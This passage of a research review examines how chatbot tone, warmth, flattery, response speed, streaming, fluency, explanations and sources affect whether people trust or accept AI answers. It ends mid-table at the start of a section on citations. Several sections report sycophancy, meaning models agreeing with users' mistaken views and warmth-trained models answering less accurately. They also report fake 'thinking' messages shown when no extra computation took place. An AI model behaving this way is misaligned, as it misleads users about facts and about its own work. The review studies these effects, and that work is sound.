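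The harm that confident wording does in practice depends on how well a chatbot's tone matches its accuracy. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that language models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedging was a valid but weak sign of error. A user who accepted every unhedged answer and rejected every hedged one would have accepted 89% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones. Hedges would be more useful if they were better placed. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging only the wrong answers cut acceptance of those answers from 59% to 34%.

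### Warmth

Warmth needs to be tested separately from confidence because an answer can have either one without the other. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognized themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants.

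Some participants saw neutral answers. Others saw the same answers rewritten to include emojis, emotional words, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly closing offer to keep talking. Everyone could use a web search button or any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

A warm tone roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers (p = .030). It had no detectable effect on whether they checked the answers or on how many questions they got right. Yazan and colleagues suggest that when sources conflict, warmth nudges people to side with the chatbot without their noticing.

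The emphasis on wrong answers may be misplaced, because the estimated effect of warmth on right answers was nearly as large. With a warm tone, the estimated odds of acceptance were 2.1 times as high for wrong answers and 1.9 times as high for right ones, though the result for right answers narrowly missed significance (p = .057). If both estimates are about right, warmth made people more inclined to accept answers whether they were right or wrong. But the effect for all answers together was smaller and also not significant (p = .077). The result for wrong answers was the only significant one for warmth in the paper's eight main models, so it could easily be a chance finding.

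Even if the effect is real, it may not have made people wrong more often, because each question had four options and some people who accepted the warm chatbot's wrong answer might otherwise have picked a different wrong one. The experiment may also understate the effect of a very warm chatbot, since participants rated the warm version only 5.66 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 4.78 for the neutral one. Only seven people mentioned tone when explaining how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of them disliked it. One complained that it was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

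People's general trust in chatbots was a better predictor of what they did. Each one standard deviation increase in trust was associated with about 31% lower odds of choosing the correct answer when the chatbot was wrong, and about 72% higher odds when it was right. These effects canceled out overall because the chatbot was right half the time, but more trusting users would probably do better with a chatbot that is usually right.

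Trusting users were also much less likely to open a website that wasn't an AI tool. Checking looked largely like a personal habit, since 82 participants opened such sites for all six questions and 63 never did. However, participants answered the questions about trust after the task. Although these questions were about chatbots in general, someone who had just caught this chatbot in several errors may have reported less trust. Part of the link between trust and accuracy could therefore come from accuracy affecting trust.

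Yazan and colleagues varied the warmth of answers without changing what they claimed. Training a model to be warm may also change what it claims. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. No users judged whether to trust the answers, so the results cover the models' accuracy but not people's trust.

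The researchers took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and instructed GPT-4o to make them warmer while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They trained each model on the rewritten responses and compared it with the original model on trivia, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. Warmth training raised error rates by 7.4 percentage points on average, ranging from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medical questions. The paper's summary gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.

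The gap in error rates between the warm and original models widened to 11 points when users stated a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is London" when asking for the capital of France, and to 11.9 points when users said they were sad. As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so training on rewritten text doesn't by itself explain the warm models' extra errors. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

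The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and math, except for one small model that scored lower on general knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests might conclude that the warm version was just as reliable. The five models date from 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm makes it less reliable. If the effect carries over to current chatbots, a warm one could give its users more wrong answers while its tone makes them a little readier to accept each one. To test that, researchers would have to give people both versions of a model and see whether they notice the difference in accuracy.

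### Flattery and agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users, or to agree with them even when they are wrong. Praising a question doesn't affect whether the answer is right, but telling users that their mistaken theory is correct makes the answer wrong. Many experiments vary flattery and agreement at once, which may be one reason their results conflict.

In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people did a task with a chatbot, which gave some of them false answers that matched what they seemed to believe. These participants chose to rely on it only 58% of the time, and their stated trust fell over the task, while stated trust rose in the group with an ordinary chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by contrast, participants rated a sycophantic model as more capable and more moral, and their stated likelihood of using it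 again was 13% higher. The second paper dealt with conflicts between people, where there is seldom a clear fact to show that the model was wrong to agree.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that the paper on interpersonal conflicts compared a sycophantic model with one instructed to be the opposite. The difference in trust may therefore have arisen because sycophancy raised trust in the first model or because disagreement lowered trust in the second.

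*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps separate these explanations because it included a model with no special instructions. In the study, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, with one of four versions of the same model. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth was the default.

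People trusted the accuracy-first version less than the default (3.73 compared with 4.26 out of 5) and found it less respectful. They didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default. This fits the second explanation, in which people rate a chatbot lower for disagreeing with them but not much higher for flattering them more. The default may already have been agreeable enough, since it sided with users' stated views more than 70% of the time in separate tests.

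Those tests also measured accuracy when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the default 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. The participants never saw these results, and the policy questions they discussed had no correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer a less accurate chatbot when they can see its errors. Naveed and Fain note that they didn't separate agreement from tone, and the accuracy-first version may have lost trust because it sounded colder.

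*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) tested compliments and agreement separately in an experiment with 224 people. The chatbot either complimented the user or stayed neutral, and either moved toward the user's position or kept its own. Moving toward the user's position lowered trust when the chatbot also paid compliments, but raised trust when its tone was neutral. Compliments may make agreement look insincere, which would give users some warning. If so, agreement is most likely to mislead people when the tone is neutral.

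People's trust ratings can also fail to reflect the harm caused by a chatbot's agreement. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo and Kazemitabaar (2025) gave beginners a chatbot to help with a complex problem. One version endorsed their misconceptions, while the other corrected them but still opened with praise such as "Great idea". People relied more on unhelpful advice from the first version, and only the second significantly improved their performance. Yet they rated the two as equally reliable, and 71% noticed no sycophancy. Since both versions were friendly, the harm probably came mostly from the agreement.

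The best evidence against strong fears about flattery is an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, in which 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some of them discussed the decision with a chatbot. The standard chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's initial leaning. Even so, people who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they used it than if they had no chatbot. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot also made people slightly more accurate. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

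People may still be susceptible to flattery. A more sycophantic version of the chatbot brought people together less, although it still didn't push them further apart than having no chatbot. Participants also rated this version as less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, so only an unusual amount misleads them. In support of this, the chatbot pulled people who used AI tools at least weekly further from their initial leanings than it pulled less frequent users. The frequent users may have learned to discount flattery, though the two groups may also differ in other ways. One session can't show whether someone who talks to the same flattering chatbot for months becomes easier to persuade.

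## Does response speed affect how much people trust an answer?

Response speed affects what people think of an answer, but there is little evidence that it changes whether they trust it. People rate a chatbot's answers as slightly more thoughtful after a pause, and they like an answer less when the whole text appears at once. The effect on reliance is mostly unknown, because few experiments on response speed recorded whether people accepted wrong answers.

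### Two, nine or twenty seconds

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, asked 240 US adults who regularly use AI assistants to do three writing tasks with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. Each person waited the same time for every answer to begin (2, 9 or 20 seconds), and the text then appeared at the same pace for everyone. About half the participants had creation tasks, such as inventing a slogan for a software product. The others had advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who was considering a career change.

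Waiting 20 seconds instead of 2 had no detectable effect on how many prompts people sent or how often they copied answers. The type of task had more effect on the number of prompts, which averaged 6.2 for creation and 5.1 for advice.

People rated the answers as more thoughtful and useful after waiting 9 seconds than after 2, but trust didn't differ significantly between the delays. Thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 out of 7 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. The increase from 2 to 9 seconds is about a third of a standard deviation. Usefulness rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9, with no further gain at 20. Average trust was between 5.80 and 6.19 in all six groups.

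The effects are small and appear in two of seven ratings. If the significance threshold were adjusted for seven tests, the thoughtfulness result (p = .007) would barely pass and the usefulness result (p = .028) would fail. The lack of an effect on trust is also uncertain, because the study had only about 80 people per delay. If trust ratings varied as much as thoughtfulness ratings, it could easily have missed a difference of 0.3 points.

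Participants saw different responses, because GPT-4o answered whatever each person typed live, and the software held each answer back until the delay was over. The study therefore didn't directly test whether a short pause can make "the same response" feel more thoughtful, as Tan is quoted as saying in *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, a press article from the researchers' engineering school, NYU Tandon. Tan and colleagues assigned the delays at random, so the answers should have been about equally good on average, and the delay probably did cause the higher ratings. But it may have done so partly by changing the prompts. Twelve people, seven of them in the 20-second group, described changing how they prompted to avoid more waiting, for instance by putting more information into each prompt, and fuller prompts may get better answers.

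Tan and colleagues also excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than assigned. The allowed overrun was 0.4 seconds in the 2-second group and 4 seconds in the 20-second group, so the exclusions probably didn't affect the groups equally.

The study didn't measure whether people accepted wrong answers. A slogan can't be factually wrong the way a date can, and copying a chatbot's draft doesn't show that someone believed a false claim.

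### What people take a delay to mean

One explanation for the higher ratings is the effort heuristic, people's tendency to judge work by the effort that seems to have gone into it. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites research in which people rated a poem or a painting more highly when they heard that it had taken longer to make. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, 140 participants noticed a delay, and about 31% of them took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

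A delay can also look like a malfunction. About 14% of the same 140 people suspected a technical problem, most often after the longest waits. One wrote that the response time "made me question if my internet cut off".

Even when people read slowness as effort, they may not give a machine credit for it. Chen and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people judged slow predictions from algorithms to be less accurate and relied on them less, because they thought prediction should be easy for an algorithm. If that explanation is right, a 10-second wait might make people trust a chatbot more when it reviews an essay but less when it adds up a bill.

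People also judge a delay by what they expect of software. In an older laboratory experiment cited by Chen and colleagues, 202 people asked a chatbot about mobile phone plans, and it replied either almost instantly or after an average of 2.3 seconds. The experiment measured social presence, the feeling of being in contact with someone, rather than trust. The delay raised social presence from 3.12 to 3.80 out of 7 among people who had never used a chatbot, but lowered it from 4.25 to 3.74 among those who had. These effects canceled out, leaving overall averages of 3.71 and 3.76.

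The usual explanation is that newcomers expected the chatbot to reply like a person typing, while experienced users expected it to reply immediately, as most chatbots did at the time. Expectations have since changed, and the slow chatbot in that experiment was about as fast as the fastest one in Tan and colleagues' study.

*Explaining the Wait* (Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass, 2024) tested whether explaining a chatbot's response speed affects trust, in an online experiment with 194 people. One chatbot replied instantly, and the other took longer to give longer answers. Some participants also saw a short message justifying the speed. The message increased trust in the instant chatbot but had no effect on trust in the delayed one, perhaps because people found the delay normal and needed no explanation. The researchers set both speeds artificially and note that such messages don't necessarily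 describe how the system works, so a message about speed can raise trust without being accurate.

### Streaming text and "thinking" messages

Most chatbots stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. Chen and colleagues studied what happens without streaming on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. To save money, the site sometimes reused an earlier answer from the same model to the same question. It chose at random whether to show a visitor a stored answer or a new one. A typical stored answer filled the screen in 0.3 seconds, while a new one took 4.3 seconds.

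Instant answers did much worse than streamed ones, although the site's designers had expected faster answers to seem more reliable. Across 1,005 votes with a clear winner, instant display lowered an answer's chance of winning by about 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 17 to 34). The wording of the answers doesn't explain this, because among 265 texts that received votes in both forms, the same text won 57% of the time when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also labeled the instant version "incorrect" 7 points more often and "complete" 23 points less often.

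One reason may be that people give credit for work they can see. In experiments on simulated travel websites, which Chen and colleagues cite, people valued a service more when they watched it search, and the number of sites it searched made no difference. Another possibility is that people skim a block of text that appears all at once. Chen and colleagues suggest testing the first explanation by telling half the readers that software sets the pace regardless of the work done. The effect should shrink for those readers if it came from apparent effort.

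Instant answers also got fewer thumbs-up reactions when both answers appeared at once, but the drop was about half as large as when the second answer was still being written. The contrast with an unfinished answer therefore accounts for only part of the drop.

These votes measure preference rather than trust, and many of the questions were simple, such as the capital of France. The researchers also did not check which answers were right, so the extra "incorrect" labels could mean that instant display helped people notice errors, or only that it made them harsher on right and wrong answers alike.

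Slower streaming didn't earn an answer more votes. In 324,029 conversations on the same site, Chen and colleagues used busy periods at the model providers to estimate the effect of extra waiting. Doubling the time an answer took changed its chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 points. The longer wait also made visitors about 1.3 points less likely to ask a second question, from a base of 23%. This doesn't contradict the result from Tan and colleagues, who varied the wait before the first word and kept the streaming pace the same.

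A controlled experiment found much smaller effects of pace. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, asked 297 people to imagine writing with an AI tool that added prewritten text at different speeds. The ratings below run from −2 to 2.

| Pace | Words per minute | Quality | Trustworthiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 160 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Medium | 600 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
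| Fast | 6,000 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

People rated quality highest at the medium speed, which is slightly faster than most people read, but their ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly between the three speeds. Trust fell clearly only when the letters appeared backwards or in random order. One participant said the slow version "gives you an illusion that the computer is using more power". The gap may have been wider on compar:IA because its visitors had to choose between two answers, and even a slight preference can decide a vote.

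Some chatbots show a "thinking" message while the user waits. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people ask a chatbot for help with a bad habit or a difficult feeling. Before getting suggestions, two groups saw a five-second panel stating the chatbot's aims, which stressed expertise for one group and emotional support for the other. A third group saw no panel. The chatbot generated its suggestions from the same instructions in all three groups.

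The expertise panel raised a score for "understanding and trust" from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100, but ratings of competence didn't change significantly. Only one of the four questions behind that score was about trust, and the rest were about whether the chatbot understood the person. The group without a panel also had no five-second wait, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the wait from that of the text. The emotional panel lasted just as long but didn't significantly raise the score, which is weak evidence that the text mattered more than the wait. Real reasoning traces present the same problem, because they give people an argument to read as well as a longer wait.

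*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a "thinking" message using AI advice whose accuracy was known. Participants answered science questions with advice from a simulated AI and reported their trust throughout. When trust fell below 5 out of 10, some saw "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the next piece of advice, although no extra computing took place. The message didn't noticeably reduce underreliance or improve decisions.

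Making people wait 10 seconds after the advice before they could decide worked better, reducing overreliance when trust was above 8. This pause gave them time to think about an answer they could already see, whereas they had nothing to check during the first pause. But participants in this experiment learned whether their decisions were right, so those with low trust had often just seen the AI fail. A fake "thinking" message might have more influence on people who have noticed no errors.

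### When is waiting time a useful cue?

An artificial delay doesn't help users judge whether an answer is right if right and wrong answers are delayed equally often. The time a reasoning model spends computing could be more informative, because the model writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, and a longer trace usually means a longer wait. Whether a long wait is a good sign depends on what the user compares it with.

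A slower response can be a good sign when comparing different modes or models. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), letting a model reason for longer generally improves its performance, up to a point. A user who chooses a chatbot's slower "thinking" mode for a hard problem may well get a better answer.

Within one model, however, an unusually long wait is more often a bad sign. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted models' answers to math problems into ten groups by the length of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93% of the time in its best groups, where the reasoning was fairly short, but only 62% and 44% of the time in the two groups with the longest reasoning. Someone who took the longest waits as a sign of care would have put the most trust in answers that were right only about half the time. Length made little difference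 for another model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

Hard questions explain part of this pattern, but *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that shorter traces tended to be more accurate even among attempts at the same question. Length itself probably does little harm, since *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) found almost identical accuracy when traces followed the same plan in more or fewer words. A long trace seems to be a sign that the model is struggling, as hesitation can be in a person.

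How well the cue works also depends on the task. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measured how often output length correctly ranked a right answer above a wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance. On one set of math problems, the figure was 84% to 93% for eight models. It fell by 8 to 22 points when length was applied to a different kind of task, and length carried over worse than any other signal in the study. *U-Space* (2026) found that the lengths of right and wrong answers overlap too much for length alone to show whether a particular answer is right.

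Users have even less information, because they see how long an answer takes but not how long the reasoning trace is. On compar:IA, answers from the same model with the same amount of text and reasoning often took half or twice the usual time. Someone who waits 40 seconds instead of 20 can't easily tell whether the question was hard for the model or the servers were busy.

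## Do fluent writing and longer explanations make wrong answers more convincing?

Adding an explanation probably makes people more willing to accept a wrong answer. A longer explanation makes them more confident in an answer but no better at judging whether it is right. The evidence that fluent writing alone makes wrong answers more convincing is much weaker. Most chatbot experiments add reasons, detail and length together, and none seems to have varied only how easy an answer is to read.

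### Why easy reading can feel like truth

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in information. Clear print, simple sentences and an easily understood voice all increase it, and so does having read or heard the same statement before. People can mistake this ease for a sign that a statement is true.

People can be more likely to believe a statement when its color makes it easier to read, even though the color has no bearing on whether it is true. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, some in colors that were easy to read and some in colors that were harder. The students called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, which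 on a yes-or-no judgment would raise the share of statements called true from 50% to about 55%.

In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) pooled two new online studies of color contrast with earlier results and concluded that the effect of easier reading on judgments of truth may not be robust. In the new studies, people read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones but didn't judge them any truer.

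Repeating a statement has a larger effect, about half a standard deviation, and has been studied far more. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies, with 31,184 participants in total, of whether people rate a statement as truer when they encounter it again. But repetition is a poor proxy for fluent writing. Someone who encounters a claim twice may remember it or assume that several people believe it, and neither happens when a chatbot states a claim once in good English.

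Fluency may matter less when people have other information to judge by. In an experiment in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, people judged statements by whether they came from an expert. Pictures that should have made the statements easier to process had no effect.

Treating fluency as a sign of truth can be reasonable. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* uses Bayes' theorem to argue that fluency is a reliable cue if most of the statements a person has encountered are true. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposes that people learn how to interpret fluency from how well it has predicted truth in their experience. If so, people who keep finding that fluent statements are false should come to rely on fluency less, but chatbot users seldom get the feedback they would need to learn this.

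Studies of AI text haven't yet isolated the effect of fluency. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls people's trust in fluent falsehoods the "Fluency Trap". In its experiment with 81 people, fabricated summaries got an average rating of 6.28 and true ones 5.78 when people had only the text to judge by, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .43). There is thus no sign that people could tell the two apart. But all the summaries were fluent, and clumsily written falsehoods might have fooled people just as well.

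A direct test of fluency would need two versions of each answer, one easier to read than the other, with the same claims and the same length. Asking an AI to polish the text may not produce such a pair, because the rewrite can also change how certain the claims sound. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines how language models distort certainty when they rewrite text. If "may" becomes "is", the more fluent version is also more confident. The closest result may be an experiment by Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman, in which trust fell when an AI tool's letters appeared backwards or in random order. This made the text harder to read as it arrived, but it also made the tool look broken, which could itself have lowered trust.

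### Longer explanations

The best evidence on length comes from Steyvers and colleagues, who compared how often a model was right with the model's own confidence and with people's confidence in its answers. They measured the model's confidence using the probabilities it assigned to possible next words, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own short answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

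The 301 participants each judged 40 answers. They saw only the question and the model's written response, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. The table shows the AUC, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Questions | Answers that were right | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
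| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 55% | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 63% | 78% | 59% |

If confidence scores roughly follow bell curves, these figures correspond to a d′ of 0.9 to 1.1 for the models and 0.3 to 0.4 for people. The models' probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

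People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, though the choice of questions may explain part of that. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the set probably included more hard ones than usual. Participants who expected a model's normal accuracy would then have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the models' own confidence was a much better guide to which answers were right on the same questions.

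In the second experiment, 179 people read responses that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest responses had about nine words and gave no reasons, as in "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

People were more confident in short explanations than in the nine-word responses, and most confident in long ones. The Bayes factors were above 100 for the first difference and 25 for the second, meaning the data were at least that many times more likely if the difference was real than if there was none. Bayes factors don't measure how large the differences were.

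The longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC, where 50% is chance, was 54% for long explanations and 57% for the nine-word responses, and the data were about four times more likely if length made no difference to AUC than if it did. People who read only nine words had little to go on except what they already knew, so explanations of around 100 words evidently gave readers nothing more they could use.

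One of the physics questions suggests why. It was about what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the right answer was velocity. GPT-3.5's short, confident explanation was that velocity is conserved in collisions, which is false (momentum is). A physics teacher would spot the error, but most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects and probably couldn't.

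The long explanations contained more detail as well as more words, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. Steyvers and colleagues cite research on peer review that isolates it better, in which people found longer reviews of scientific papers more persuasive even when the information in them stayed the same. None of the experiments in this section tested bullet points or headings.

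People's preference for long explanations may also affect how chatbots write. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their responses. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this could make explanations too convincing, but they didn't test the idea.

### Wording that follows the model's confidence

The wording of the responses separately affected people's confidence, which was lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure" and highest after "I am sure", with Bayes factors above 100 at each step. Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's actual confidence.

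The researchers tested the effect of matching an explanation's wording to the model's confidence by reusing data from the second experiment, in which the wording varied whatever the model's confidence. They kept only the judgments in which the two happened to match, and did not show matched explanations to new participants. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy than it had been with the default explanations. People were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models. In a press statement about the study, UC Irvine (2025) says the tools "can be trained" to give such explanations, but the researchers only simulated the effect of matching and trained no model.

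Better judgments of the AI didn't lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people answered after seeing the model's answer, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't change this, because knowing that option A is doubtful doesn't tell a person whether to pick B, C or D. Such wording could still help someone who can look up the answer.

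### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how explanations affect people's answers as well as their confidence. The researchers gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from an invented AI called Theta. Theta answered four correctly, and participants never learned which. Each response came with or without an explanation and with or without links to three sources. People could open the links but weren't supposed to search the web themselves.

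The researchers created the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was right and, separately, why the wrong answer was right. They limited each response to one paragraph because ChatGPT's usual responses varied a lot in length and layout.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ (recalculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
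| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, which makes d′ negative. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible.

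Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 9 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 7, averaged over responses with and without sources. Treating the responses as independent gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 4 to 14 points and 2 to 11 points. Explanations therefore seem mainly to have made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Without sources, explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 4.6 points, with an interval of about −2 to 11, so that comparison alone is weak evidence of overreliance.

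Whether such a shift does harm depends on how often the AI is right. When answers had no sources, explanations raised the share of correct final answers from 44.5% to 47.7%. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 80% of the time, their scores would rise from about 58% to 66%.

Explanations changed what people said about the responses much more than whether they accepted the answers. Explanations of wrong answers satisfied people about as well as explanations of right ones. When responses had no sources, adding an explanation raised ratings of how well the response justified its answer from 2.58 to 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones. It also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71% to 28% for right answers and from 65% to 28% for wrong ones.

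Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Compared with the answer alone, they raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation undid most of that drop, and people who saw both sources and an explanation accepted 76.9% of wrong answers. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when the AI was wrong (5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92 without sources).

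Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time if they clicked and 24.2% if they didn't, compared with 19.5% when there were no links. Clicking probably helped, but people who chose to click may also have been more careful in other ways. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the experiment didn't test misleading citations.

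Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so readers had a chance to catch those errors without outside knowledge. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one (p = .002).

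The contradictions happened to occur in ChatGPT's explanations for three questions and weren't planted by the researchers, so people may have found those wrong answers less believable even without the contradictions. Many people still accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. Some probably skimmed the explanation, and others may have noticed the problem but had no better answer.

### Narratives with AI judges

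Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Quality Without Usefulness* that confidence in wrong judgments rose with more information, but their judges were AI models standing in for human readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 made all 2,730 judgments, most of them about forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. In the first of five experiments, the models estimated how far off each forecast was and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

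When the models judged wrongly, their confidence averaged 3.46 with the least information and 3.90 with the most. The fullest version included a written narrative explaining the forecast, but the narrative seems to have contributed little. Across all judgments, right and wrong, statistics about the forecast and the forecasting system raised confidence from 3.33 to 3.81. Adding the narrative raised it to 3.92, a further increase that wasn't significant (p = .62).

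The second experiment repeated this last comparison and did find a significant increase in confidence, from 3.81 to 3.95 (p = .002). It also tested narratives written for a different week. Confidence with these was 3.90, an increase that narrowly missed significance (p = .051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text matters, regardless of its content. This is plausible, but a nonsignificant difference between real and mismatched narratives (p = .12) doesn't show that they have the same effect.

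In the last experiment, the researchers corrupted the input data so that some forecasts were unreliable. The models flagged 30% of these forecasts without narratives and only 15% with them. But narratives also raised the share of reliable forecasts that the models correctly accepted, from 95.0% to 98.3%. Recalculating d′ from these rates gives about 1.1 in both conditions, so the models told reliable from unreliable forecasts about equally well with or without narratives. The narratives made them more likely to call any forecast reliable, much as explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers. Lukassen and colleagues think it plausible that the problem is larger with human readers, but they did not test this.

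### Are people using explanations as evidence?

People may have good reason to believe an answer more when it comes with an explanation. They can check the explanation, and failing to find a flaw is some evidence that there isn't one. Even readers who can't check it may have learned that people who can explain an answer usually know it. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against the AI when it gave no explanation. That is sensible if they assumed that an AI that can answer correctly can also explain its answer.

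The presence of an explanation, like that of a hedge, helps people judge whether an answer is right only if right and wrong answers include explanations at different rates. Half of Theta's right answers and half of its wrong ones had explanations, so having one didn't indicate whether an answer was right. Participants had no way of knowing this, so their mistake may have been a false belief about how the AI worked rather than careless reading.

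Some results suggest that people use the content of explanations. People were less likely to accept contradictory explanations, and in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers but did not detectably raise acceptance of wrong ones. The length effect found by Steyvers and colleagues suggests the opposite, because the extra text raised people's confidence without helping them spot errors.

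If acceptance rises equally for right and wrong answers, the question remains open, because even careful readers would show this pattern if they lacked the relevant knowledge. A better experiment would vary the reasons and the ease of reading separately, keep length and tone constant, and compare each version with an answer that has no explanation. The two accounts predict different changes in acceptance under this design.

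| Explanation | If people use the reasons | If people respond to fluency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant reasons, easy to read | Rises | Rises |
| Relevant reasons, harder to read | Rises | Little change |
| Irrelevant text, easy to read | Little change | Rises |
| Irrelevant text, harder to read | Little change | Little change |

If all four versions raised acceptance about equally, the amount of text would be the more likely cause. People would still need to be able to follow the reasons in the harder text, or the second row would test comprehension instead. Lukassen and colleagues cite studies in which users found empty explanations, which are similar to the irrelevant text, as satisfying as useful ones. But satisfaction doesn't show whether those users would have accepted a wrong answer.

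## Do citations raise trust even when they do not support the answer?

Citations probably raise trust slightly, whether or not they support the answer. In two experiments, people rated AI answers as a little more trustworthy when they had citations. They mostly missed bad citations because few of them checked the sources. Both experiments measured how much people said they trusted the answers. There is much less evidence on whether misleading citations lead people to act on wrong answers.

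### From naming a source to supporting a claim

The table shows several ways an answer can refer to evidence, using the newsletter writer's question about the first picture of a planet outside our solar system as an example.

| What the answer has | Example | What can still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
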